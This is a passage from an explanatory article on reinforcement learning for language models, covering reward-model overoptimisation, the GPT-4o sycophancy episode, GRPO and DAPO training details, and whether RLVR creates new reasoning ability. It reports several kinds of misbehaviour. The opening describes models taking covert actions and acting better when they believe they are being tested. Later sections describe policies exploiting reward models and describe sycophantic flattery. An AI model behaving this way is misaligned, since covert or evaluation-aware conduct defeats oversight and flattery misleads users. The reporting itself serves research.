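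These models often wrote in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested, and the new training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested, and the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%. In some of the remaining cases, the model cited the rules correctly and acted covertly anyway. In another experiment, continued training for performance alone raised the rate again.

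### How over-optimisation lowers true quality

Training hard enough against an imperfect grader can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because having people rate the policy throughout training would have cost too much. They treated this model's "gold" score as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then fitted smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and trained policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

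For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the improvement over the starting point. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. To see the shape, take a = 1 and b = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration:

| Distance d | 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 7.4 | 10 |
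|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in gold score | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0 | −1.51 |

At a distance d of 7.4, the policy is no better than when it started. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a slightly better reward model can help a lot. For example, reducing b to 0.4 moves the peak out to 4.5 and raises it to 1.79.

Gao and colleagues give two main explanations for the shape of the curve. Part of any proxy score is noise, so a search for high scores also selects answers that were overrated by chance. Under simple assumptions, this slows the gains but doesn't reverse them. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

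Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance. In this setting, the KL penalty worked like ending the run early, because it stopped the policy sooner on the same curve. The researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. A developer can also collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, splitting the run into k such rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · log k, at least while k is small.

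The curve also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted methods that learn directly from preference pairs, such as direct preference optimisation, when GPT-4 judged answer quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

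√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning resembles picking the best of n random draws from a bell curve, where the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of log n. A larger K allows a more selective choice, while more comparisons make it possible to tell which answers are good, and the scarcer of the two sets the limit. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%.

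Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, which matters because Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same gain.

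### User approval and sycophancy

Both experiments treat the gold score as the truth, so they cannot show what happens when the raters themselves prefer the wrong answer. Such preferences can lead to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that it had focused too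 much on short-term feedback.

A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose an answer that corrects the user gets 1.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from predicted user approval, while an answer that agrees gets 0.6 and 0.8. The correction scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0, if approval counts half as much as the main reward, but agreement scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2, if both count equally. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its own. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode does not show how much of the damage came from the buttons.

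OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. A small group of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. The automated evaluations also looked good, but they included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched the update anyway. It later promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), GPT-5's documentation describes a post-training reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

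Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases agreement with a false belief. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. At the optimum of the penalised objective, this probability changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the usual normalising constant. Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 more than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. A model that agrees 20% of the time at the start will agree 65% of the time at the optimum, but one that starts at 1% will reach only about 7%. Firm knowledge thus gives some protection even when the reward is biased.

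Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy when the reward favours correction. The team traces the bias to raters who favour agreement, perhaps because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to evade.

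Recent test results depend on the kind of sycophancy being measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which studies where in training sycophancy emerges, uses separate tests for giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions and protecting the user's self-image. Some recent models do very well on the older kinds of test. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and test showed no sycophancy. The same researchers then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten accounts of personal conflicts in which the writer had been judged to be at fault. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model accepted the writer's framing in five. Such small samples give only a rough idea of the rates.

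A much larger comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found the milder kind in all 102 models it tested, which came from 17 companies and included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, each model gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it, and newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. Some of that support may have been deserved, since counting considerations does not show whether the user was right.

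## Training reasoning with answers that can be checked

A user's approval is a poor guide to whether a calculation is right, so for mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result. The procedure is short, but teams that tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results in 2025 found that small details of how the model was updated made a large difference.

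### Running the training

Training starts with problems whose answers a program can parse. For *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University collected 17,000 mathematics problems. They had a language model rewrite questions so that the answers became integers. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

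A problem is useful for training only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, which depends on the base model as much as on the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME problems, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's post-trained version. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a small Llama model also gained little until the researchers had trained it further on mathematical text.

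The model then writes a group of answers to each problem. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. It limited each answer to 32,768 tokens at first and later doubled the limit. DeepSeek gave equal weight to the reward for a correct result and the format reward, which checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs.

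The trainer converts the rewards into advantages, which are signed weights, and uses them to update the model's parameters. Developers watch for instability during training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists what to check first for common symptoms. For example, if every reward is zero, the code that extracts the answer may be at fault. Another warning sign is a collapse in entropy, which measures how varied the model's next-token choices are. The reward alone can mislead. In one run Verma describes, it rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

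### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) computes the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. As in the simpler update, a group with identical scores provides no training signal, because every numerator is zero.

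DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where a learned reward model still scored the answers. The group average replaced PPO's second network, the value network. That network is hard to train because it must make a prediction at every token, while only the last token receives a reward. Training with GRPO on 64 answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

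The standard deviation also determines how much a group teaches. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of G answers are correct, the update for that problem is

σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely, and s₋ is the average direction that makes the wrong answers more likely. The multiplier σ is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.433 when two in eight are correct and 0.331 when one in eight is correct. The result holds for right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

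If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G answers get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Hard problems therefore waste most of their groups unless the groups are large:

| Chance of solving the problem | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 | Wasted groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
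| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would yield no update. Groups of 64 would cut this to 17% but require eight times as many samples per problem. The model had solved about 11% of the problems in either all or none of 64 recorded attempts, so larger groups would rarely help it with those.

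### Clipping and the KL penalty

To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and split them into 16 batches. By the last batch, the trainer had already updated the model 15 times, so the answers came from a slightly outdated policy. Rounding differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can widen the gap, as *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. GRPO corrects for the mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio

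ρ = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the answer

Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, limits how far one set of answers can move the model. For each token, the trainer maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip forces ρ into the given range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so nothing pushes the token's probability higher. With a negative advantage, the push downwards stops at 0.8. The minimum keeps the update active when a probability has moved the wrong way, for example when a token from a correct answer has become less likely.

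The limit is proportional, so it restricts rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before training stops raising it, while one at 0.9 can rise freely because its limit would be 1.08. In early runs, the DAPO team saw entropy collapse until some groups contained nearly identical answers, and suspected that this asymmetry was stopping rare but useful tokens from becoming common. They raised the upper limit to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, since reducing it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which lets a probability rise elevenfold and removes any lower limit. It warned that low values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and high values risk instability. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) calls the existing variants largely heuristic, and the large differences between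 these settings support that description.

DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty for R1-Zero, with β = 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many other recipes, including DAPO, drop the penalty because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that removing the penalty also frees the memory the reference model would occupy. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (October 2026), a method for writing fast code for Huawei's Ascend chips, still uses the penalty, along with DAPO's uneven clipping.

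### The main corrections to GRPO

The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one does. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead. In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the steady growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek saw as the model learning to think for longer, may therefore have come from the formula.

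Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. The advantage is then the reward minus the group average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is the same, up to a constant factor, as the advantage in RLOO, an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 under Dr. GRPO. Under RLOO, the other seven answers average 1/7, so the advantage is 0.857, which is 8/7 of 0.75.

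The extra weight may be useful if the goal is to solve hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. After 150 steps, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88%. But Dr. GRPO drops the division, which also shrinks every update by at least half, so part of the gap may come from a smaller step size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses another distortion, which neither version removes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only groups with at least one correct answer produce an update. With eight answers per group, the average reward in those groups is about 0.13 instead of 0.01, so the rare correct answer looks less exceptional than it is.

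DAPO discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It also gives every token in a batch equal weight, so long answers count for more than under the original formula. Answers that hit the length limit get special treatment too, because sound reasoning can simply run out of room. The penalty grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. The team added the changes one at a time to the training of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba:

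| Training recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + replace groups with identical scores | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps. The table shows that the full recipe works, but the size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the changes. Replacing uninformative groups gave the largest gain, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it steers training towards problems of medium difficulty, because hard ones rarely produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers. *Reinforce-Ada* instead varies the number of samples per problem. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct answers.

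Another group of corrections changes the ratio. GSPO, from 2025, computes and clips a single ratio for the whole answer, which smooths out jumps at individual tokens. According to Verma, this prevents collapses in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. An update can change which subnetworks handle a token, which abruptly changes the token's probability. Ratios for individual tokens remain common. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) lists DAPO and two methods from 2026 among those that use them.

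### Scoring the steps instead of the result

All these methods use an outcome reward, a single score that credits every step of an answer equally. A process reward scores each step separately. In DeepSeekMath's version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of 1, −0.5 and 0.5, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 1, those in the second get 0, and those in the third get 0.5.

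The scores usually come from a learned process reward model, which needs labelled steps. People can label them, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions. An automatic method instead continues the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that automatic labels are often worse than human ones, and that filtering them by agreement between methods helps. They also report that adding up step scores is a main cause of exploitation, and that giving each step the lowest score from that point on reduces it. In the example, the first two steps would each get −0.5, so a later success could not offset the bad step.

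DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 and gave them up for three reasons. It is hard to say where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. Finally, the policy learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at picking the best of several finished answers, but not worth the extra computing power during training.

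DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many continuations and concentrates on promising ones. The Go program AlphaGo used it, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. The company said its failures did not prove that either approach was unworkable. Later in 2025, *DeepSearch* (2025) brought tree search back into RLVR, with a different rule for choosing which partial solution to extend.

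Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between outcome rewards and step rewards. Outcome rewards are easier to specify and harder to exploit, but they may reinforce correct answers that rest on bad reasoning. Step rewards can guide learning sooner, but a model may learn to imitate the look of careful reasoning. Most current methods use outcome rewards.

### How little a score tells the model

A yes-or-no score carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per answer is

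H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per answer | 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

When a policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, a success carries about 6.6 bits and a failure only 0.014. A hundred attempts therefore provide about eight bits, however long the answers are. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that takes a million tokens. A grader with more possible results can provide more information, such as up to 3.5 bits per answer if it counts how many of ten tests a program passes, though partial credit also gives the policy more to exploit.

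Pre-training provides a target at every token, while reinforcement learning may need thousands or even millions of tokens for one score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this difference cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more computing power when the model answers, or about 10,000 times more for reinforcement learning.

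Ord also argued that expanding reinforcement learning had added little to total computing time because it started so small. By DeepSeek's figures, for example, R1's reasoning training added only about 5% to the computing time spent on its base model. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total by about 45%, but another tenfold increase would quadruple that new total.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, strengthened the argument in *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought* (2025) by pointing out that models often succeed at new, hard tasks far less than half the time. These low success rates are also a reason to choose problems carefully and start from a strong base model, since both increase the information gained from each answer.

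The argument's weak point is that it treats all bits as equally valuable. Much of the information in web text concerns wording and incidental facts, while the reward depends on whether the model solved the problem. R1-Zero's 5.3 million correctness scores contain at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose fivefold during that training. Researchers dispute whether such gains are new abilities or more reliable use of old ones, but either way a small amount of information can improve performance substantially. The next gain may require more.

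Later measurements support part of Ord's case. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. Performance followed an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling, and early results predicted the outcome of a run lasting 100,000 GPU-hours. Returns therefore diminish within a recipe. But some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, so extrapolating from one company's chart can be too pessimistic.

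Developers can also reuse earlier training. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a model already trained with reinforcement learning to help train a new one. When the new model picks a token to which the older model assigns a much lower probability, the older model supplies a replacement. The method does this for only one answer in each group of 16, and only during the first 60 training steps. It needed fewer steps than DAPO to reach the same AIME scores, but training the older model also costs money, so the method saves money only if that model already exists.

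Reasoning models have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, but this progress does not show how much computing power reinforcement learning now requires, because developers rarely publish how much they use.

### Tasks that no program can check

Many questions have a correct answer that people can phrase in different ways, so a simple program would not recognise it. A language model can instead compare the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek found this reliable for answers of a phrase or a sentence, but not for long or open-ended writing, which may have no single standard of correctness. Yang and colleagues note that even human raters disagree substantially about creative work. For such tasks, developers use reward models, rubrics, judging models or supervised fine-tuning on good examples. Some methods return written criticism instead of a score.

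R1 combined several of these. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

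Another reward measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek first trained reasoning with rule-based rewards alone, and added the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage. When it used them for longer, the policy began to exploit the reward model.

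## Judging whether reasoning ability has grown

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before or only became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers call this second kind of gain sharpening. Training that only sharpens stops helping once the model reliably solves every problem the base model could solve occasionally.

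### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers usually tell the two apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average of this figure over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k, the score measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve within k attempts.

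Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts. Training made the model nine times as accurate but left it unable to solve half of the problems.

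Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k of them would include a correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A model that fails a problem on every attempt may still be able to solve it. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so it would eventually solve any problem with unlimited attempts. Coverage is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

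### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested public models that other teams had trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using six benchmarks that ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version. Programming tasks and mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

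The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition collection, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| New problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| New problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 63.9% |

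After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and coverage of new problems fell by more than 4 points. Five other algorithms, including PPO and DAPO, gave results within a few points of GRPO's, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter much less here than the starting model.

Lucky guesses could inflate coverage. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, and to 5 of 6 from AIME. The programming results are less likely to be due to luck, because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

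The gain in pass@1 still has value, because one correct answer among 256 helps only if something can pick it out. A test suite can do this for a program, but someone who asks a chatbot for a single explanation needs the first answer to be right.

### Longer training and curricula

One objection is that ordinary runs are too short to produce new abilities. In 2025, NVIDIA reported that training for much longer with its ProRL recipe expanded what a model could solve. ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's answers. It uses GRPO with several measures to keep answers varied, including DAPO's uneven clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model.

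Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked ProRL question by question. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. The team had the models attempt each of about 3,400 questions at least 1,024 times, both before and after training. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

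The results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of ProRL succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had only sharpened an ability the starting model already had. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On a few other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested, as expected if it had gained new ability.

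Some gains and losses are chance, because a model may solve a very hard question in one sample of attempts and miss it in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains against 175 losses. It could explain the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that gained 16 questions and lost 23. The larger models in the study had little room to improve because their starting models already solved most of the questions.

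Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single set of problems, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from outside the model or reinforcement learning with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO did better than fine-tuning with one attempt per problem (41% to 36%). But coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose from 63% in the base model to 67% with fine-tuning and fell to 55% with DAPO.

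Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) combined the two in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each model, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. A teacher wrote structured solutions to 20 of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated this cycle three times.

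Curriculum training raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (a set of 500 competition problems) by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that their starting models had solved.

The main comparison does not include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Some baselines are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek built for reasoning, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 15% on MATH500. Short length limits or badly formatted answers may have lowered these scores, in which case some of the newly solved problems reflect better formatting. On Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR gave higher pass@1 and pass@256 than the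 curriculum on both MATH500 and AIME 2025.

### Small improvements that multiply

Sharpening alone can produce what looks like a new ability. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. A researcher who sampled 128 attempts would see all of them fail about 73% of the time, and would then probably record the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

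Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea on invented algebra systems, including one based on Rubik's cube moves and one on encrypted steps along a number line. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning the model now succeeded at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was 60%.

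The product of the accuracies on individual steps correlated strongly (0.69 to 0.96) with accuracy on whole problems. This supports the proposed mechanism, at least for tasks that divide cleanly into known steps. Training also damaged some single-step skills that the models had already mastered, especially in Llama and Gemma. Average reward can rise even if a model gets worse at a minority of tasks.

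The composition study and the work of Yue and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. A model with a 0.24% success rate on the five-step problem would have about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 2,048 attempts. Training therefore added nothing if ability means what a model can reach with thousands of attempts, but it added the whole ability if the model must answer reliably within eight. The second definition is usually more useful for long tasks, because the success rate shrinks with every step and no developer can run enough attempts to compensate.

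### Partial credit for rare behaviour

Partial credit can make up for a low starting rate, as it did in the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the researchers' own solutions. Partial credit also helped the model that had started at 0.5% on the film quotation. When the researchers rewarded it for how closely its text resembled the quotation, it reached nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

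This shows that denser rewards can make rare behaviour common, but it is weaker evidence that they can produce behaviour the model never showed before. The model solved the AIME problem in 3.9% of samples before training, so its pass@64 was already about 92%. When the researchers used fine-tuning to suppress the correct answer until the model never gave it, partial credit taught the model many of the intermediate steps, but it still never reached the answer.

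### Gains from random rewards

A benchmark score can rise even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in RLVR, the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

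Random rewards don't favour any answer on average, so the basic update should only add noise. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which can push noisy updates towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen, for example, often writes code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with such code grew from about 65% to more than 90%, and that accuracy rose with it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found instead that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

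Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Poor prompts may also have made the gain look larger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's accuracy, so some of the apparent learning may have only restored the lost accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team that reported the random-reward result later described an irrelevant prompt that improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone claiming better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats a base model whose prompt includes a few worked examples.

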